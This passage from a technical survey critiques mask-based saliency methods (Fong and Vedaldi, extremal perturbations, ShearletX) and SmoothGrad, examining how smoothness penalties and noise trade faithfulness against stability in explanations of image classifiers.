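The mask is also coarse. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a grid of 28 by 28 cells for the image classifier GoogLeNet, then enlarge it eightfold to 224 by 224 pixels and blur it. They start from a circle in the middle of the picture and take 300 gradient steps. Their usual weights are $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, with $\beta = 3$.

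Under these weights, deleting all 784 cells adds 0.078 to the size penalty, while deleting one cell fully and leaving its neighbours untouched adds 0.04 to the total variation penalty. The smoothness penalty therefore influences the result far more than the size penalty does.

For a picture of chocolate sauce, the optimised mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the class probability more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

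The method did less well on a test of whether the highest-scoring point of a map falls on the right object. On about 20,000 everyday photographs it succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 36.4% for the raw gradient and 41.1% for Grad-CAM. Always choosing the centre of the picture scored 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks failed on very small objects, which they blame on the size and total variation penalties.

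### How a mask can fool the classifier

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) show why some restriction is necessary in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They took a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a tabby cat and generated a mask for it without requiring smoothness. The masked picture looked almost the same to a person, but the classifier no longer recognised a tabby cat. Such a mask cannot explain where the classifier found the cat, because the whole cat is still visible.

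A linear model shows how tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a picture has 50,176 pixels. Half of them add a total of 1,000 to the class score and the other half subtract 990, which leaves a score of 10. Dimming every pixel in the positive half by 1% lowers the score by 10, to zero. The size penalty hardly discourages this, since dimming 25,088 pixels by 1% adds the same penalty as fully deleting 251 pixels, a patch about 16 pixels wide. Deep networks have just as many inputs and are approximately linear for small changes.

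Masks can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a deleted region with green may suggest grass and raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole the classifier had recognised.

These patterns are explanation artifacts, because the procedure created them and they were not evidence in the original picture. They do show that the network responds to such patterns. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge this, but they want to explain how the network behaves on ordinary pictures, which almost never contain them.

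Finer masks make the problem worse because the search has more values to adjust and so finds a fooling pattern more easily, as *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) explains. Researchers therefore commonly optimise a mask of 7 by 7 or 28 by 28 cells and then enlarge it. The same paper describes a total variation penalty that is larger when the mask changes between pixels of similar colour, so the mask's boundaries tend to fall where the picture's colours change. As with superpixels, those boundaries reflect the picture, whether or not the classifier uses them.

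### Three versions of total variation

Papers use the name "total variation" for penalties that behave quite differently. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, add up absolute differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\big|m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j}\big|+\big|m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1}\big|$$

where $Z$ is the number of pixels. Dabkowski and Gal square the differences, and Fong and Vedaldi's exponent of 3 cubes them. The choice makes no difference for a mask of zeros and ones, because every difference is then 0 or 1. It matters a great deal for masks with values in between, as these totals show (without dividing by $Z$):

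| Pattern in the mask | Absolute | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, one step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft edge, ten steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Faint speckle, 50,000 differences of 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 0.05 |

Squaring or cubing the differences makes the penalty small for soft edges, which encourages blurred boundaries. It also makes the penalty small for faint speckle, which is what fooled the classifier in the tabby-cat example. With cubed differences and a weight of 0.01, the penalty for the speckle in the table would be only 0.0005. In Fong and Vedaldi's method, the coarse grid, the blurring and the random shifts must therefore be the main protection against faint patterns, while total variation mainly shapes the strong ones.

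Dabkowski and Gal argue that optimising a mask for each image separately requires a large total variation penalty, which makes the masks blurry and imprecise. They instead train a second network to produce the masks, though its training still includes a smoothness penalty. The network learns from 250,000 images and has to produce masks that work across all of them, which makes tricks specific to one image harder to learn. To stop it from exploiting a single deletion method, they fill deleted areas with a blurred copy of the image half the time and with a random colour plus noise the other half. Once trained, the network produces more than a hundred masks per second.

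### The price of scattered evidence

Total variation can favour one explanation over another even when both have the same size penalty. Suppose a mask completely deletes four cells of an 8 by 8 grid, none of them on the edge. If the cells form a 2 by 2 block, each has two neighbours outside the block, so the total variation is $4 \times 2 = 8$. If they are isolated, each differs from all four of its neighbours, so the total variation is $4 \times 4 = 16$.

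With a weight of 0.01, the penalties are 0.08 for the block and 0.16 for the isolated cells. The scattered mask therefore wins only if the rest of its objective is better by more than 0.08. Suppose deleting the block lowers the class probability from 0.90 to 0.25, and deleting the scattered cells lowers it to 0.20:

| Deleted cells | Class probability | Total variation penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
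| 2 by 2 block | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Four isolated cells | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The search selects the block, even though deleting the scattered cells affected the model more. It would still select the block if the model used exactly those scattered cells.

The gap grows quickly with the size of the region. A square block of $k$ cells has a total variation of $4\sqrt{k}$, while $k$ isolated cells have $4k$. For 36 cells the totals are 24 and 144, and the penalties differ by 1.2. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the block scores better whatever the model outputs for the two masks.

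The penalty also depends on a block's position. A 2 by 2 block in the corner of the grid has a total variation of only 4, less than an identical block in the middle, because the formula includes no neighbours beyond the edge.

Whether this bias is a fault depends on the penalty's purpose. If the penalty only removes patterns that fool the classifier, the mask may better describe how the model handles ordinary pictures. But Stalder and colleagues also say that their smoothness term encourages attributions to "appear visually coherent", which concerns plausibility. The penalty applies in the same way to fooling patterns and to scattered details that the model really relies on, such as small spots in a medical scan.

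Anyone using such a mask should report the class probability separately from the penalties, and repeat the search with half and double the smoothness weight. If a rougher mask of the same size has a much larger effect, it should be tested with several kinds of fill. If the effect disappears when blur replaces grey, it probably came from the fill, but if it persists, it is worth investigating even if the mask looks untidy.

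### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier objective for adding up things that have no common scale. A class score, an area and a degree of smoothness are different quantities, so there is no clear way to compare masks produced with different weights. They choose the area first, and then look for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest class score:

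$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|}\;\Phi(m\otimes x)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the picture to keep, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks, and $m\otimes x$ is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred. The search is repeated for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the unaltered picture.

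To fix the area, the algorithm sorts the mask's values and compares them with a target list that has the right number of zeros and ones. For four pixels and an area of 50%, the target is $(0,0,1,1)$. A mask with sorted values $(0.1,0.2,0.8,0.9)$ has a squared distance of 0.10 from the target, while a grey mask of $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ has a squared distance of 1. Both masks add up to 2, so an ordinary size penalty would treat them as equal. Comparing sorted values also pushes the mask towards either keeping or deleting each pixel fully. The constraint still has a weight, but Fong and colleagues set it as high as the computation allows, and its exact value then has little effect.

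Fong and colleagues build smoothness into the mask by taking the maximum of the weighted neighbouring values instead of their sum. Summing them, as ordinary blurring does, would weaken small regions. For example, blurring the row $(0,0,1,0,0)$ with weights $(0.25,0.5,0.25)$ gives $(0,0.25,0.5,0.25,0)$, so the central pixel is only half kept. Taking the maximum with a kernel of $(0.5,1,0.5)$ gives $(0,0.5,1,0.5,0)$, which is smooth but keeps the centre fully. They prove that the resulting mask never changes faster than the kernel.

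Fixing the area makes masks easier to compare and lets users see how the evidence builds up as the area grows. Small masks tended to show the most distinctive part of an object, such as the fretboard of a banjo, and larger ones showed more of the object. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal area. In one porcupine photograph, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

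In the pointing test on the Pascal VOC photographs, the method found the right object 88.0% of the time for VGG16, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM. For ResNet50, it scored 88.9% and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. The masks have no single highest point, so for this test Fong and colleagues added up masks covering different amounts of the image and blurred the sum. When Fong and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, the masks changed.

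The new method still favours smooth regions, but it does so by excluding rough masks instead of weighing smoothness against the score. Fong and colleagues write that no smaller mask can produce an equally high score, but the search supports this only for smooth masks, and only if it has found the best one. A few scattered pixels might achieve the same score with a much smaller area, but the method would never try them. A fixed area can also be the wrong size for the object. Stalder and colleagues instead set a minimum and a maximum area and penalise masks outside that range. A separate penalty on size still favours smaller masks within it.

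### Which components improve a masking method

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which of the many proposed refinements helped. They trained networks to produce masks for a ResNet-50 classifier, varying one design choice at a time and keeping the best setting for the next experiment. For each mask, they drew a box around the largest highlighted area and compared it with a box drawn by a person. The table gives the localisation error in per cent, where lower is better. A mask that keeps the entire picture has an error of 50.9 per cent.

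| Design | Fixed classifier | Classifier retrained on masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Keeping and deleting combined | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Masking network uses only the classifier's last two blocks | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Previous row, with a generative model filling the holes | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Previous row, with strictly binary masks | 42.9 | 38.1 |

For a fixed classifier, it helped most to require both that the kept part be enough for a correct classification and that the rest leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. A masking network with access only to the classifier's first block had an error of 48.2, so the later layers held nearly all the useful information. Realistic infilling and binary masks, which other researchers had proposed as improvements, did not reduce the localisation error.

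Retraining the classifier on masked pictures lowered the error further, but Phang and colleagues warn that the resulting masks show what any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

No experiment removed total variation while holding everything else fixed. The settings tried did include a weight of zero, which was best in one case, where the classifier was retrained and the only goal was to make it uncertain about the remainder. In other cases the best weight was as high as 0.05, and both combined designs in the table used 0.001. So total variation helped in some designs and was unnecessary in at least one. Because agreement with human boxes guided every choice, the experiments provide little evidence about whether smoothness makes a mask more faithful.

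A masking network trained on ten pictures per class had an error only 0.7 points higher than one trained on the full set, which also casts doubt on the boxes themselves. Phang and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should reconsider both the methods and the metrics.

### Masks made of edges and textures

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that smooth masks hide too much. When a relevant texture lies on top of irrelevant detail, a smooth mask has to keep or delete both. For example, in a photograph of a child playing a harp, other methods could not separate the harp from the child.

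Their method, ShearletX, removes the smoothness constraint by masking something other than pixels. It first describes the picture as a sum of shearlets, which are small wave patterns with different positions, sizes and orientations. Long edges need only a few of them. The mask then turns individual shearlets up or down, and the explanation is the picture that the remaining shearlets form. Writing $\mathcal{S}$ for the transform into shearlets, the search maximises

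$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\Phi_c\big(\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}(x)+(1-m)\odot u)\big)\Big]-\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_2\big\lVert\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}(x))\big\rVert_1$$

The first term is the class probability after random noise $u$ has replaced the masked shearlets. The second keeps the number of shearlets small. The third keeps the total brightness of the explanation small, which removes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need. No term compares neighbouring values.

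Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous picture. As the shearlets get finer, their values shrink very quickly near a smooth area but slowly at an edge. A mask can only reduce these values, so it cannot turn the fast decline into a slow one. Real pictures have a limited number of pixels, so the theorem applies to them only approximately.

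To test the method, Kolek and colleagues designed two scores. The hallucination score counts edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the original, and divides them by the number of edge pixels in the original. If the original has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 200 new ones, the score is 0.2. The conciseness-preciseness score is

$$\mathrm{CP}=\frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}}$$

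with both quantities measured relative to the original picture. They measure information in three ways: by entropy, by the sum of absolute values in the method's own representation, and by the sum of absolute pixel values.

They computed four kinds of mask for 500 random ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet18 classifier. The smooth pixel masks were extremal perturbations with an area of 20%. WaveletX is a variant of ShearletX that uses wavelets, which represent edges less efficiently. Kolek and colleagues present the results as scatter plots:

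| Mask | Hallucination (lower is better) | Conciseness-preciseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask without smoothness | Extremely high | Highest of all when entropy measures information |
| Smooth pixel mask | Very close to zero | Below ShearletX on all three versions |
| WaveletX | Moderately above smooth masks | Below ShearletX on all three versions |
| ShearletX | Slightly below WaveletX | Above smooth masks and WaveletX on all three versions |

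The unconstrained pixel masks had the problem that Fong and Vedaldi described. In one example, the mask contained an artificial barn on top of the real one in the photograph. ShearletX avoided most of these artifacts without requiring smoothness, so smoothness is not the only protection against fooling masks.

The evidence that ShearletX explains the classifier better is weaker, because its objective closely matches the conciseness-preciseness ratio used to score it. The objective maximises the retained class probability and penalises the shearlet mask and the pixel values. An explanation that loses much of the prediction can also score higher on this ratio. Keeping 90% of the class probability with 20% of the information gives 4.5, while keeping 60% with 5% gives 12. The smooth masks also could not shrink below their fixed area, although the researchers found the same pattern with areas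 of 5% and 10%.

The hallucination score is also limited because it counts only edges that were absent from the original. A mask could delete most of a picture's edges, leave a shape that nobody had seen in it, and still score zero. In one example, the classifier had mistaken clothes hangers for a crab, and ShearletX left lines that resemble a crab. Those lines may be exactly what the classifier responded to, or the search may have assembled a crab from suitable lines, and neither score distinguishes between these possibilities.

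Kolek and colleagues found some support for ShearletX in a test they did not design. They ranked pixels by brightness in the explanation and revealed them in that order. ShearletX beat integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on two of three classifiers. When they deleted the pixels instead, ShearletX was competitive but not better. The test used only 50 images.

ShearletX is also slow. For a small classifier, MobileNetV3, it took 54.26 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.61 for a smooth mask, 7.99 for WaveletX and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. It takes roughly five times as long as a smooth mask partly because a picture has many more shearlet values than pixels. For a 256 by 256 picture, the mask has 49 values per pixel.

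*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) looks for detailed masks in pixel space. It argues that smoothness defences depend on hand-tuned settings and hide fine evidence, and instead allows an explanation to use only features that the original picture already activates in the network. This defence prevented the search from producing an "explanation" for the class limousine from a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as it could otherwise do.

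### Smoothness as an assumption about the subject

Despite these alternatives, recent methods still use smoothness penalties. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that doctors recognise by wide, twisted blood vessels. The images show the vessels on a black background. Sunger and colleagues use a smoothness penalty because they expect the important pixels to be few and to lie together along the vessels.

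SSplain minimises the classifier's loss on the masked picture plus the total variation of the mask. It also sets a hard limit on the number of pixels with nonzero values, at half the number of vessel pixels, and excludes the background from the mask. On 100 test pictures, SSplain did better than nine other methods in tests that inserted or deleted the highest-ranked pixels, and its highlighted regions were more connected. It also gave more weight to wide and twisted vessels, although the objective has no term for width or curvature.

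This agreement with medical knowledge is encouraging, but some of it may come from the set-up. The search starts from a mask that copies the brightness of the vessels, while most competing methods could assign scores to the black background. The smoothness weight is only 0.00001, so 1,000 isolated pixels would add 0.04 to the objective. The restriction to vessels may therefore matter more than the penalty. The method also favours connected regions, so the connectedness result is unsurprising.

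SSplain's advantage held only partly on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Sunger and colleagues found that it did best when inserting pixels, but worse than both occlusion and the product of input and gradient when deleting them.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains the mask generator and the classifier together. The classifier sees each picture twice, once in full and once with noise in place of the masked regions. One penalty pushes mask values towards a chosen mix of values near 0 and near 1, because dimming the whole picture could satisfy an ordinary size penalty. Another penalises total variation.

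They tested the smoothness penalty directly by removing it. These are their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy, full picture | Accuracy, masked picture | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| With smoothness | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |

Formby and colleagues write that smoothness improved both the masks and the predictions. But in their figures, accuracy was slightly lower with the penalty, and only the insertion score rose. That score may favour connected regions for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. They also say that total variation preserves sharp boundaries, but they use squared differences, which penalise sharp transitions more than gradual ones.

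The penalties suit classes with distinct objects. The paper advises against using the method for textures and diffuse patterns, because its assumptions fail there.

### Consecutive words in text

Researchers apply a similar penalty to text, where the equivalent of a mask is a rationale, a selection of words that supports a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trains one network to select words and another to make the prediction from them. A rationale has to be short and still lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

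Short selections can still be scattered, so methods of this kind also reward consecutive words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) gives the penalty as

$$\Omega(z)=\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\frac{|z|}{L}-d\Big)+\lambda_2\sum_t\frac{|z_t-z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the rationale includes word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $|z|$ is the number of selected words, $L$ is the length of the text and $d$ is the share of words that the rationale may use freely. The sum is total variation in one dimension. It counts how often the selection starts or stops.

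In the ten-word review "The acting was not, despite all the praise, any good", selecting "not" and "good" involves three changes between selected and unselected words, so the smoothness sum is $3/9$. Selecting "any good" involves only one change and gives $1/9$. Both selections use two words, which is within the free share of $d = 0.2$, so neither incurs the length penalty. Selecting everything from "not" to "good" also gives $1/9$, but its seven words exceed the free share by 0.5.

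The penalty therefore favours "any good", which reads naturally but omits the word that makes the review negative. The requirement that the rationale support the same prediction counteracts the penalty, and the two weights determine how much accuracy the search sacrifices for a continuous phrase.

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) still described both penalties as the usual way to get short rationales of adjacent words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) combines the two lines of work by optimising masks for both images and text, with a new penalty scheme intended to allow more detailed masks than Fong and Vedaldi's.

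## The argument that smoothing costs faithfulness

In a mask search, the preference for smooth shapes is visible as a weight in the objective. SmoothGrad has no such weight, but critics argue that it sacrifices accuracy for smoothness all the same. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A smoothed map describes a surrogate, a smoother function than the model itself.
2. The surrogate differs from the model.
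3. A map that describes a different function misreports the model.
4. Therefore, a smoothed map misreports the model.

The first premise is true of SmoothGrad, whose map converges to the exact gradient of an averaged class score. The second is true of nearly every network, and the difference can matter. At a noise level of 0.05, SmoothGrad gives the rippled function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ the same slope, 1.00, as the straight line $g(x) = x$. But moving $x$ from 0 to 0.016 raises the line by 0.016 and the rippled function by 0.116, about seven times as much. Someone checking whether tiny changes can swing a model's output would miss this in the smoothed map. Mehrpanah and colleagues object more generally that models which behave differently can have the same smoothed explanation.

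The third premise is weaker. Averaging $f(x) = x^2$ over Gaussian noise gives $x^2 + \sigma^2$, which is a different function with the same slope, $2x$, so the smoothed map is identical to the raw one. A more careful argument needs a measure of how far apart the gradients are, instead of the functions, and a reason why a map should show the gradient at a single point.

### Stability at the price of faithfulness

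Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, worry that an attacker could change an explanation by slightly altering the input. They call an explanation robust, or input-stable, if such alterations barely change it. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model automatically gives robust explanations.

If the model is not robust, composing it with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust. SmoothGrad does this with a Gaussian kernel. Tan and Tian prove that SmoothGrad's explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust, and report supporting evidence from six explanation methods and four network architectures.

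They conclude that a method "may also become less faithful when it becomes more robust", contrary to what people commonly expect. They say that the argument holds for any model, but smoothing doesn't make the map less faithful for a linear model, because SmoothGrad returns the model's gradient exactly at every noise level. The result therefore shows that a more stable map isn't necessarily more faithful, but not that every increase in stability reduces faithfulness.

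It also matters how they measure faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that with Gaussian perturbations and Euclidean distance, Tan and Tian's metric is equivalent to gradient matching:

$$\mathcal{L}(E) = \int \lVert E(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

Here $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$. The raw gradient scores zero by definition, and any map that differs from it scores worse.

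A small example shows the trade-off that this definition produces. Suppose two nearly identical pictures have gradients of 4 and −2 for the same pixel, as they could on the zigzag function described earlier. To find a compromise between matching these gradients and keeping the two scores similar, we can minimise

$$(E_1 - 4)^2 + (E_2 + 2)^2 + \lambda (E_1 - E_2)^2$$

| Weight on stability $\lambda$ | Scores $E_1, E_2$ | Squared distance from the raw gradients | Difference between the scores |
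|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3, −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Very large | 1, 1 | 18 | 0 |

The last row is the worst by gradient matching. Yet 1 is the zigzag's overall slope, the one that matters for larger changes.

Tadesse and colleagues prove that minimising a sum of this kind over all inputs is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a standard way to estimate a smooth function from noisy measurements. The raw gradients are the noisy measurements, and the explanation is the hidden function behind them. Whether the calculation departs from the truth or estimates it therefore depends on whether the raw gradient is the truth or a noisy measurement of it, and the mathematics of the trade-off gives no reason to prefer either view.

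Tadesse and colleagues make a more practical objection, that SmoothGrad's settings are a poor way to control the balance between faithfulness and robustness. In their experiments, changing the settings could shift both in unintuitive ways. They prefer to optimise the explanation directly, with a weight for each property.

### What the bounds prove about more noise

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how stable saliency maps are when the training data changes, rather than the input. They measure how far a network's map is from the average map over all training sets of the same size. The stability error is the most that this distance can change when one training example changes, averaged over the randomness of training.

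They prove an upper bound $U_{\text{raw}}$ on this error for the raw gradient, which shrinks as the training set grows. For SmoothGrad, the bound is

$$U_{\text{smooth}} = U_{\text{raw}}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

where $K$ depends on the network's weights, $c$ on the size of the training steps, and $\beta$ on how sharply the gradient of the training loss can change. The bound falls towards zero as the noise level $\sigma$ increases. Ye and Farnia describe the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it slower. If $\beta c = 1$, for instance, halving the bound takes four times as much noise.

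The formula guarantees an improvement over the raw gradient's bound only when $\sigma$ is greater than $K$. In a five-layer network whose weight matrices all have norm 1, $K$ is 0.25, so the usual noise level of 0.15 would give a higher bound than no noise. SmoothGrad may still be more stable in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it at that setting.

A second result concerns the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the raw map of the same network. Ye and Farnia take the worst case over training sets and pictures, and prove that

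$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the weights. Gaussian noise moves the picture by a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and $\Lambda$ limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 388, so the bound is very loose unless $\Lambda$ is small.

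This upper bound only limits how large the fidelity error can be, so it can't support Ye and Farnia's reading that the error grows with the noise. For $f(x) = x^2$, the smoothed and raw slopes are equal, so the error is zero at every noise level, even though any bound of this form rises with the noise.

The bound also requires the gradient to change gradually, which it doesn't in ReLU networks. The function $\max(0, x)$ is a two-layer ReLU network with weights of 1, so $\Lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. At $x = 0.001$ its raw slope is 1. With $\sigma = 0.01$, about 54% of the noisy samples are positive, so SmoothGrad gives 0.54. The error is 0.46, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.01. The claim that more noise means a larger error therefore depends on the experiments, which used ReLU networks.

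### Comparing maps from two networks

Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of a dataset, using ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. As they raised the noise level, the two networks' smoothed maps consistently moved closer to each other and further from their own unsmoothed versions. They saw the same pattern with ten ImageNet networks, and describe it as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance.

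Some of this was inevitable. The fidelity error is zero without noise, so any smoothing that changes the map must increase it. Averaging gradients that point in different directions also makes the result smaller, which reduces the distance between two maps even if their patterns are no more alike.

Ye and Farnia also compared maps using two measures that depend less on the overall size of the scores: structural similarity and the overlap between each map's 500 highest-scoring pixels. They calculated overlap as the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set. They used 512 test pictures, 15% noise and 100 copies. Swin-T is a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a small convolutional network.

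| Difference between the networks | Method | Structural similarity, raw → smoothed | Top-pixel overlap, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training data | Integrated gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
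| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap in every row, doubling it for raw gradients of networks trained on different data. Agreement was still poor, since an overlap of 0.122 means the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 before smoothing and about 5 by chance. Structural similarity did not always rise, and it fell for Grad-CAM and for integrated gradients on the last pair of networks.

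These results are more favourable to SmoothGrad than those of Woerl and colleagues, who found that adding it to integrated gradients hardly changed the agreement between networks on Imagenette. The two teams used different measures and different numbers of noisy copies, which may explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make different classifiers look alike, so more similar maps are not necessarily better.

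Ye and Farnia advise users to favour fidelity when they debug a misclassification and stability when they want to learn about the data. The advice about stability is sound, since a pattern that changes with the training sample is weak evidence about the disease or animal in the picture. But smoothing alone may not make maps stable enough for that if nearly 400 of the top 500 pixels still differ.

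Whether the raw gradient is the right standard for faithfulness depends on the question being asked. Ye and Farnia write that it is "natural to define the ground truth saliency map as the vanilla one", meaning the raw gradient map. That choice needs justification when someone suspects that a network misread a photograph because of a watermark and wants to know what would happen without it. Removing the watermark is a large change, and the raw gradient may predict its effect badly.

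### Why sharp changes in the score produce speckle

Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that if the speckle in a raw map comes from the way the network computes its score, a smoothing method that removes it hides part of that computation.

Their theorem relates two frequency spectra, one for how abruptly the class score changes as pixel values change and one for how abruptly the map's scores change from one pixel to the next. They prove that, for images whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the high-frequency ends of the two spectra fall off at proportional rates. A network whose class score has sharper transitions should therefore have a more speckled gradient.

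The proof uses the theory of very wide networks to approximate the network by a sum of kernels, functions that measure how similar the picture is to each training picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues then simplify to one training picture and follow the brightness of both pictures along a line of pixels. Where the two curves cross, the difference $d$ between them changes sign.

The kernel of a ReLU network resembles $e^{-|d|}$, whose slope jumps from 1 to −1 as $d$ passes through zero. The map therefore flips from strongly positive to strongly negative between neighbouring pixels. With a smoother kernel such as $e^{-d^2}$, the slope passes through zero gradually, and so does the map.

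This idealised account assumes a particular kernel, at least one crossing, and a difference that is roughly linear around the crossing. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution where the kernel theory becomes counterintuitive, and they rely on experiments to show that the conclusion also holds for ordinary networks.

If we accept the theorem, speckle isn't an error in computing the gradient. Proponents of the argument go further and take speckle as evidence that the network relies on high-frequency information for its predictions. The rippled function shows that this second claim doesn't follow from the first. Its slope varies wildly because it has sharp transitions, but they never change the output by more than 0.1. A network could have a speckled map for the same reason and still base nearly all its decisions on broad trends.

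The term "high-frequency information" is also easy to misread, because a score that changes abruptly with pixel values is different from one that relies on fine texture in the picture, such as fur or wood grain.

### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

To measure how speckled a map is, Mehrpanah and colleagues use its expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\,d\omega$$

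where $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. They first replace the scores by their ranks, so that a few very large values don't dominate. If a map had 80% of its power at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 10, its expected frequency would be 2.8. Removing half of the power at frequency 10 would lower it to 2.0.

They define the explanation gap as the total squared distance between the gradients of the model and of the surrogate. This is gradient matching again, so the raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Since most methods never write down their surrogate, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap by how much a method changes the expected frequency:

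$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}(e_f) = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e_f)\big|$$

The table gives the expected frequency of each method's maps, multiplied by 10,000, with the estimated gap in brackets. The first two networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ordinary ReLUs and one with a softened version. The other two are pretrained ImageNet classifiers.

| Method | ReLU network | Softened-ReLU network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
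|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

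Grad-CAM roughly halved the expected frequency on ResNet50, from 0.263 to 0.133, the largest gap in the table. SmoothGrad had a large effect on the small ReLU network, little effect on ResNet50 and almost none on the transformer. Guided backpropagation made ResNet50's maps more speckled than the raw ones, which also counts as a gap because the formula takes an absolute value.

Two maps can disagree even when the estimated gap between them is small. Shifting a map sideways or rotating it leaves its expected frequency unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage. But if one map highlights a bird's beak and another has the same highlight moved to the tail, their estimated gap is zero, although they indicate that the network used different parts of the image. Two maps with quite different spectra can also have the same average frequency.

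A change in expected frequency therefore proves that the method altered the map, but the lack of a change doesn't prove that the map stayed the same. SmoothGrad's figure of 0.001 on the transformer could mean that smoothing hardly changed the maps, or that it changed them in ways that cancel out in the average.

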